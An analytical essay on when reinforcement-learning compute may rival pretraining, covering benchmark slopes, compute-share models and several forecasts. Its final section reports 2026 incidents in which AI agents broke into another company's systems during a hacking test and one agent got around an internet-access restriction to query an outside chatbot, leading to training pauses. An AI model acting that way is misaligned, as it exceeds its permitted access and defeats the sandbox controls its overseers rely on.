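Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year on the same index, but the other 8 points shouldn't all be credited to RL. Reasoning models also use more inference compute, and the non-reasoning series ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, before the recent improvements in pretraining. Epoch AI also dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

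The index may also exaggerate how broad the gains are. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to verify. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam makes a stronger claim based on OpenAI's data on its own research work: the length of task that the company's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark extrapolations had predicted.

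### Reasoning past the training limit

Ord's slopes come from early reasoning models, which may have been unusually limited in how far they could extend their reasoning. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) asks what happens when a model uses more compute on a task than it used on tasks during training. If a model was trained on rollouts of up to 100,000 tokens, its performance might stop improving at that length, or it might still be rising at a million tokens. Tillman calls the continued improvement "compute extrapolation".

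To keep a few unusually long training tasks from changing the answer, he measures from a threshold N, chosen so that the tasks using over N FLOP apiece together took up at most 1% of the training compute. The extrapolation ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain the earlier trend predicts. If a model scores 50% at N and 60% at ten times N, where the trend predicts 70%, the slope is 0.5.

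Tillman thinks o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had little or no compute extrapolation, and that developers only began to master it in the year before his essay, perhaps only in some domains. Recent tests are consistent with this. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that around 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. The newest models kept improving beyond 100 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within the standard budget. Extra compute helped most where agents could check their own work, for instance by running code. But outsiders don't know how long the training rollouts were, so they can't tell from these results how much of the improvement was extrapolation.

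If Tillman is right, RL can be considerably more productive than the o1 graph suggests. A million-token rollout takes at least ten times as much compute as a 100,000-token one and still receives only one score. If a model extrapolates to longer rollouts, its developer can train it on the shorter ones and still get some of the benefit of the longer ones. But this would strengthen Ord's claim about deployment costs, because users would get those gains only by paying for very long answers.

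### The RL share these slopes imply

Even if a tenfold increase in compute improves performance much less in RL than in pretraining, the best budget can still give RL a large share. Ord estimates that a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute gives the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute. In the simple logarithmic model, pretraining's coefficient a is therefore three times RL's coefficient b, so the best share for RL, b/(a + b), is 25%.

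| Assumption | RL increase equal to 100 times more pretraining | Best RL share |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's figures | 1,000,000 times | 25% |
| Villalobos and Atkinson's low end | 10,000 times | 33% |
| Villalobos and Atkinson's high end | 100,000,000 times | 20% |
| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts | About 40,000 times | 30% |
| Ord's figures with the RL slope doubled | 1,000 times | 40% |

Estimates of how much RL compute would replace a hundredfold increase in pretraining differ by a factor of 100,000, but the best share of compute to give RL stays between 20% and 40%. Under all of these assumptions, a developer that gives RL 1% of its compute would therefore gain more from putting the next unit into RL than into pretraining. If it split compute equally between the two, the next unit would bring one and a half to four times as much improvement in pretraining as in RL.

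In the logarithmic model, the best share stays fixed as budgets grow, but in the chess experiments it rose. Published benchmark curves can't show which pattern large language models follow, because no company has released RL curves for several base models with known amounts of pretraining. The curves therefore can't establish the date or budget at which the marginal-return crossover would occur.

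## Forecasts: when RL was expected to catch up, and what happened

Most forecasts that give dates are for the equal-spending crossover. The clearest came from Epoch AI, which projected in May 2025 that RL compute would probably reach the scale of the largest training runs by 2026. Cursor's Composer 2.5 probably passed the equal-spending crossover in May 2026, but its RL used far less compute than the largest training runs, and the companies behind those runs have disclosed too little to show whether Epoch's projection came true. None of the forecasts below gives a date for the marginal-return crossover, but several identify what would hasten or delay it, usually the supply of training tasks rather than chips.

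### Horizon length and compute thresholds

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, was forecasting something broader than RL. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her formula was

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

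F is the compute the model uses for each "subjective second", the amount of thinking a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of samples needed to train the model. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds pass before the model receives feedback on its performance.

Cotra put F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP and P at about 3 × 10¹⁴. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reduces the formula to H × 10³⁰ FLOP, which gives these values:

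| Time until feedback | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 5 minutes | 3 × 10³² FLOP |
| 8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| 3 years | 10³⁸ FLOP |

Horizon length therefore quantifies the penalty for RL's late feedback, much as Ord's count of bits later did. This penalty is relevant to the from-scratch crossover and, less directly, to marginal returns.

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She also described a way around the penalty, using the example of automating customer-service calls. A developer could train a model on internet text, fine-tune it on call transcripts, and then apply RL against a reward model built from people's ratings. Her best guess was that the horizon for this problem was much shorter than a call, because much of the work is learning to write sensible English, for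 which the horizon is closer to one token. OpenAI used nearly the same sequence of steps to train InstructGPT.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows how much this can save. The figures above imply 10¹⁴ samples for 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, or one for every three parameters. R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, and its RL used 5.3 million scores, or one for every 127,000 parameters. This doesn't refute the formula, because R1-Zero was not a transformative model. But the long-horizon stage can evidently be short when the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining.

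Later experiments partly supported the formula. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* found that the compute needed for RL still follows a power law in model size, with a similar exponent, and that the multiplier can vary a lot between environments. Cotra's report had a median date of 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). A later analysis, described in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that she had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), an error that has little to do with RL.

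In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined that computers suddenly became a trillion times faster in 2016. In this scenario, DeepMind trains AlphaStar with 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³, and OpenAI does the same with GPT-3. He used the thought experiment to examine his own timelines and did not predict when RL would catch up.

Nobody can test this forecast yet, because doing so would take about 10³⁵ FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, estimated in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that the largest site planned for OpenAI in 2026 could pretrain a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 25 million times less. Even 10³⁵ FLOP might not be enough for the from-scratch crossover in language, since the random model in the ten-token example needed far more to get its first success.

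Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, also from 2021, is a fictional history of the following five years. In the story, developers in 2025 build a system around a large pretrained model and fine-tune it with RL until it plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts. In 2026, the same approach produces AI assistants. As in the story, companies did add large-scale RL to pretrained models rather than replace pretraining, but they started in 2024 and mainly used maths and programming tasks instead of games.

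### Extrapolating the growth of RL

In January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that AI companies were at a unique "crossover point". He meant that a powerful new method was still cheap enough for small increases in spending to bring large gains, which is different from the four crossovers defined here. In his example, which Epoch AI quotes, raising the RL budget from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains". The benchmark slopes support this claim about marginal returns at very low RL shares.

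Amodei said companies were aiming to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on RL. Epoch AI estimates that this would buy more than 10²⁶ FLOP, based on what it cost to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. The largest RL compute estimate based on public information is for Composer 2.5, at most 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same price per FLOP, that would cost no more than $70 million. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may well have spent far more, but they haven't published the amounts.

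Epoch AI based its projection on OpenAI's o3, which used ten times as much RL compute as o1 and was released only four months later. The compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If both trends continued, RL would soon use as much compute as an entire large training run, and from then on it could grow no faster than total compute.

The time this takes depends on the gap at the start and on the difference between the growth rates:

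months = 12 × G / (12/m − log₁₀ 4)

G is the gap between RL compute and total compute in orders of magnitude, and m is the number of months RL compute takes to grow tenfold. If m is 4, RL compute grows by 3 orders of magnitude a year while total compute grows by 0.6. The gap then shrinks by 2.4 orders of magnitude a year, so if G is 2, it closes in ten months.

| Gap at the start | RL grows tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
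|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 3 orders of magnitude | 11 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 14 months | 20 months | 27 months |

Epoch AI suggested that the most compute-intensive RL might be near DeepSeek-R1's level, which it put at 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, a little over two orders of magnitude more. Counting from May 2025, RL would have caught up between December 2025 and the middle of 2026.

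But R1-Zero's RL took only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the gap from that starting point was about 4, which moves the date to between July 2026 and August 2027. OpenAI may have been well ahead of DeepSeek by then, and Epoch AI noted that o1, and especially o3, could have used more RL compute than R1. Still, correcting the only starting point with a public basis delays the crossing by ten months at the four-month pace.

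The calculation also estimates when RL alone will use as much compute as the largest training run, which is a stricter test than when RL and pretraining will use equal compute. At the four-month pace, RL reaches half of that amount about a month and a half earlier, and a developer with a small base model can reach equal compute much sooner still.

xAI's chart for Grok 4 appeared two months after the projection but can't confirm it, because the bars may measure chip-hours. Composer 2.5 came a year after the projection, on a base model that took far less compute than the largest runs. If those runs grew fourfold from 10²⁶ FLOP during that year, Composer 2.5's RL used at most a twelfth as much. The projection was therefore about right for one coding model under the easier test, and remains unconfirmed under the one that Epoch AI actually set.

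The assumed growth rate has proved less accurate, at least at Cursor. Between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, released two months apart, the upper limit on RL compute nearly doubled, a rate of tenfold every seven months. The comparison is rough because both limits include some non-RL training, but growth would be expected to slow once RL takes up most of the budget.

Epoch AI added that progress in reasoning models might slow once RL compute had caught up. Benchmark progress had not slowed by mid-2026, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast, partly because nobody outside the companies knows whether RL had caught up by then. Epoch AI also allowed that better data and algorithms might have driven most of the progress and might continue to do so after compute growth slowed.

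### How many tasks a pretraining-sized RL run needs

Epoch AI also warned that RL could run short of suitable problems before it ran short of compute. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil tried to quantify this in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025). They run Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, each of which consists of a task, the software the model works in, and the check that scores the result.

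They started from DeepSeek-R1, which by their account trained on roughly 600,000 maths problems. A person spending five minutes on each would need about six years of round-the-clock work. They put the largest pretraining runs at 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,000 times the compute they attributed to R1. An RL run of that size, with the same number of attempts per problem, would need about 6,000 years of tasks, which they rounded to 10,000 as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

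This estimate also rests on the figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1. With the corrected figure, the same reasoning gives about 570,000 years, because the original figure implies almost 900 rollouts, or attempts, per problem, while R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts allow only about nine. Cheng and colleagues found that as many as 512 rollouts per problem could be worthwhile at large budgets, which would reduce the requirement to about 10,000 years. So Barnett and colleagues' estimate may be reasonable for a developer that repeats each task hundreds of times, but a developer that preferred variety to repetition would need many more tasks.

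Barnett and colleagues compare 10,000 years of tasks with the effort behind *Grand Theft Auto V* or Windows Server 2008. But they count every hour of the year, including nights and weekends, so 10,000 years is about 88 million hours, or 44,000 working years of 2,000 hours. If programmers paid $100 an hour wrote every task by hand, and each hour's worth of tasks took an hour to write, the tasks would cost $8.8 billion. By comparison, 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $1.2 billion at the price Epoch AI used for DeepSeek-V3.

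They proposed to solve this with replication training, which reuses work that people have already done. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The original program serves as the answer key, much as existing text does in pretraining. They expected this to do for RL what GPT-3 did for language models, producing a system that adapts to new tasks instead of doing well only on those close to its training. They acknowledged that good tests take a lot of engineering, that programmers seldom have to copy software exactly, and that the method probably wouldn't teach high-level management or planning.

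Cursor's method of deleting features for Composer 2.5 to restore closely resembles the idea, and it gives some support to the prediction about where tasks would come from. The larger prediction, a jump in generality, is harder to check because outsiders can't tell which improvements came from a wider range of environments.

### Better environments and the existing trend

Others made a similar but more urgent argument that companies had scaled up RL on crude environments, and that capabilities would jump as soon as good ones arrived. Ryan Greenblatt answered them in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He agreed that better environments would drive a good deal of progress, but thought they had already driven much of the progress since late 2024, so environments would have to keep improving just to maintain the trend.

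His reasoning bears on the marginal-return crossover. He argued that a company moving people and money into environments takes them from other work that was probably not much less productive. That describes a developer near the best split, where moving a little compute between uses barely changes the result. He counted perhaps two advances in around 20 years that had clearly broken the trend, deep learning at scale and possibly generative pretraining, and did not think RL on reasoning models was another.

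The record so far mostly favours Greenblatt. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose by about 11 points a year in the months before GPT-5 and 15 a year afterwards, a smaller acceleration than the optimists expected. Because the index measures overall capability, it can't show how much of the rise came from RL environments.

Greenblatt also calculated that $1 billion would buy a developer 10 million environments at $100 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. He suggested it would be reasonable to spend about as much on building an environment as on the compute to train in it, which he estimated at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to $1 each.

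Readers thought this was too low. One commenter at Redwood Research thought it was off by a factor of 10 or 100. Another reader, jsd, pointed to an estimate of $7.50 per rollout, based on 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. With 64 rollouts at a time and five uses of each task, that comes to $2,400 per task.

If the readers are right, the supply of tasks limits RL less than it seems to. A run with $1 billion of compute gets through 100 million tasks at $10 each, but only about 420,000 at $2,400 each. Expensive rollouts make it easier to spend a large budget on RL and to justify careful work on each environment. They bring forward the point at which spending on RL equals spending on pretraining, but they don't make RL more productive.

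Nesov, commenting on Greenblatt's Alignment Forum copy of the post (2025), based a forecast on how slowly companies turn a new idea into a leading model. After ChatGPT, Anthropic took about a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI, and Google took more than two. By analogy, he expected developers to get good at RL with verifiable rewards in 2026 or 2027. The continued gains of 2026 fit both this forecast and Greenblatt's view that nothing unusual was going on.

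A company's purchases of RL environments are a poor guide to how much RL it does. Founders of environment companies told Epoch AI that they often can't see how customers use the environments. A customer may run RL in them or just collect successful attempts for supervised fine-tuning. One founder said that companies trailing the leaders tend to prefer supervised fine-tuning because a very large RL pipeline is hard to build.

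### Tasks that a developer can repeat

Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, described RL spending in June 2025 as generally small compared with pretraining spending. They expected it to grow enormously but did not say when the two would be equal, and they treated environments as one of the main obstacles. An environment has to run a task thousands of times, respond quickly, recover from crashes, and keep the model from exploiting loopholes in the scoring. Most environments run on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, so a developer needs a second set of machines. Agents that use websites also encounter the sites' defences against bots.

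Long tasks also slow RL training in a way that more chips can't fully fix. R1-Zero's RL took about 10,400 steps in 198 hours, or 69 seconds per step. Patel and AJ note that computer-use tasks often last several hours. If each rollout took three hours and training waited for it to finish, the same number of steps would take more than three and a half years. Running more rollouts in parallel would make each step more informative but wouldn't shorten it. Developers can let some rollouts continue while the model trains on others, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself.

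Patel and AJ's advice on hardware has held up well. They pointed out that generating rollouts, unlike pretraining, doesn't need all the chips in one place, which Cursor later showed by using separate clusters. They also noted that companies could generate rollouts on chips left idle when customer demand is low.

In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took the argument about repetition further in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He argued that models had improved much more slowly at using computers than at programming because a task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project. A program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item on Amazon, but a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout because Amazon will block them.

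He acknowledged other causes, such as the shortage of good visual data in pretraining and how much context video takes up. He also expected the problem with computer use to be temporary. Developers can build copies of Gmail or Slack for agents to practise on, and models can build the copies themselves once they program well enough.

Starting a company, winning a lawsuit or running an election campaign may take months or years to produce a result, and nobody can return the world to its starting point and try again. To train a model on "start a profitable business" using GRPO with groups of eight attempts, a developer would have to start eight businesses from the same position, in the same market, at the same moment.

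Patel describes the industry's plan as a bet that skills from repeatable tasks will carry over to unrepeatable ones. He calls this an open empirical question but leans toward doubt. He cites Amodei's remark that models may do worse on contexts longer than those they trained on, but admits he may be reading too much into it. The UK AI Security Institute's results on very long cybersecurity runs are mildly encouraging for the bet, but a developer can check and repeat those tasks, so they don't test whether skills carry over to unrepeatable ones, which is what Patel doubts.

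RL still needs human work after the environment is built. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel notes that companies raise a model's initial pass rate by paying experts to write examples, scoring rubrics and explanations, and he puts the number of experts at hundreds or more per skill. A developer choosing between RL and pretraining for law or accounting therefore has to count wages as well as compute.

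If Patel is right, the date of the marginal-return crossover will vary by field. RL could already be the better use of the next unit of compute for programming, and could become so for office software once good copies of it exist. In politics or business, RL could stay behind until someone finds a method that learns from far fewer attempts. Patel hopes for models that keep learning from their work after release, which would be a new kind of training that neither trend in Epoch AI's projection includes.

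Researchers at several companies share part of this concern. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published in September, Patel asked three of them for the most likely technical reason the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge, of Zyphra, described models that excel at anything turned into a benchmark or an environment but still fall short in the real world. He thought this outcome unlikely because RL already produces some of the necessary generalisation. John Schulman, of Thinking Machines, largely agreed with Millidge's account and expected progress to stay limited by whatever models do worst, particularly where they have poor judgement or can't check their own work. He said that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person a hundred times more productive.

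Charlie O'Neill, of Baseten, said the current combination of transformers and RL may be far from the best learner that could run on a chip. All three were discussing AI progress in general and didn't say when any of the crossovers would happen. Their comments do suggest that RL's measured returns could stay high while its returns in practical work lag.

### If text or money runs out first

RL could also become the better investment because pretraining gets worse. *Slowdown After 2028*, which Nesov wrote in the spring of 2025, contains the figures for such a case. Mixture-of-experts models learn more per unit of compute, but they need more text for each active parameter. Nesov estimated that a model using one thirty-second of its parameters at a time might need 240 tokens per active parameter, against Chinchilla's 20. Since training compute is 6 × N × D, setting D to 240N gives

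C = 1,440 N²

For a budget of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, N is 1.7 trillion active parameters and D is 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets that companies had disclosed held 36 to 40 trillion tokens. Developers can train on the same text about five times with little loss, which makes 40 trillion tokens equivalent to 200 trillion. The 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP that Nesov thought possible by about 2028 would require 1,400 trillion tokens, and developers would have to repeat text far more times than works well. He expected much of that compute to go to something else, such as training on video, unless RL had scaled far enough to use it.

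The marginal-return crossover could then arrive without any improvement in RL. But Nesov's ratio of 240 is extrapolated from experiments with much smaller models and datasets, and AI-written text may extend the supply. OpenAI's record of falling pretraining loss in 2026 gives no sign that the company had reached such a limit.

In the same essay, Nesov wrote that no public evidence showed RL with verifiable rewards scaling usefully beyond a modest amount, and that he expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028. He took seriously the idea that RL only draws out what the base model can already do. Part of the answer came sooner than he expected, from Khatri and colleagues' long runs in 2025 and Cursor's results in 2026, though neither reached the budgets he was writing about.

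He also expected total compute to grow more slowly. Between 2022 and 2026, the computing power of the largest training systems was on course to rise about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies spent more. At that pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, and he doubted that anyone would pay for the 2030 system unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Growth would then fall to about 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which chip performance per dollar improves. Commenters argued that lower profit margins on chips and rising production could soften the slowdown.

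These rates apply to RL once it takes up a large, stable share of the budget. A tenfold increase takes 22 months at 3.55-fold growth a year and nearly seven years at 1.4-fold. A developer who fell short of the marginal-return crossover by a factor of ten could therefore wait between two and seven years, depending on how much investors were willing to pay.

Nobody in these discussions had a firm idea of the best split of compute between RL and pretraining. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, one forum commenter noted the lack of papers on the question and gave examples ranging from ten times as much RL as pretraining to a fortieth as much, which puts RL's share of the combined FLOP between 91% and 2%. The chess experiments and the benchmark slopes have since made the extremes look less likely, but a forecaster in 2025 had no sound way to use a compute trend to predict when RL's marginal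 returns would match pretraining's.

### The pauses of 2026

Compute trends also don't account for companies' decisions to pause training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then suspended RL training aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

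OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It planned to resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

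The August pauses had a small effect compared with the other uncertainties. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, two weeks without growth leaves it about 23% below trend, whereas the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 was off by a factor of 100. An open-ended pause could matter much more. Pauses are also likely to affect RL more than pretraining, because a model in pretraining only predicts text, while an agent in RL runs programs and may reach the internet. A forecaster who expects more pauses should put the equal-spending crossover later than the compute trend alone implies, especially for models that learn by using tools.
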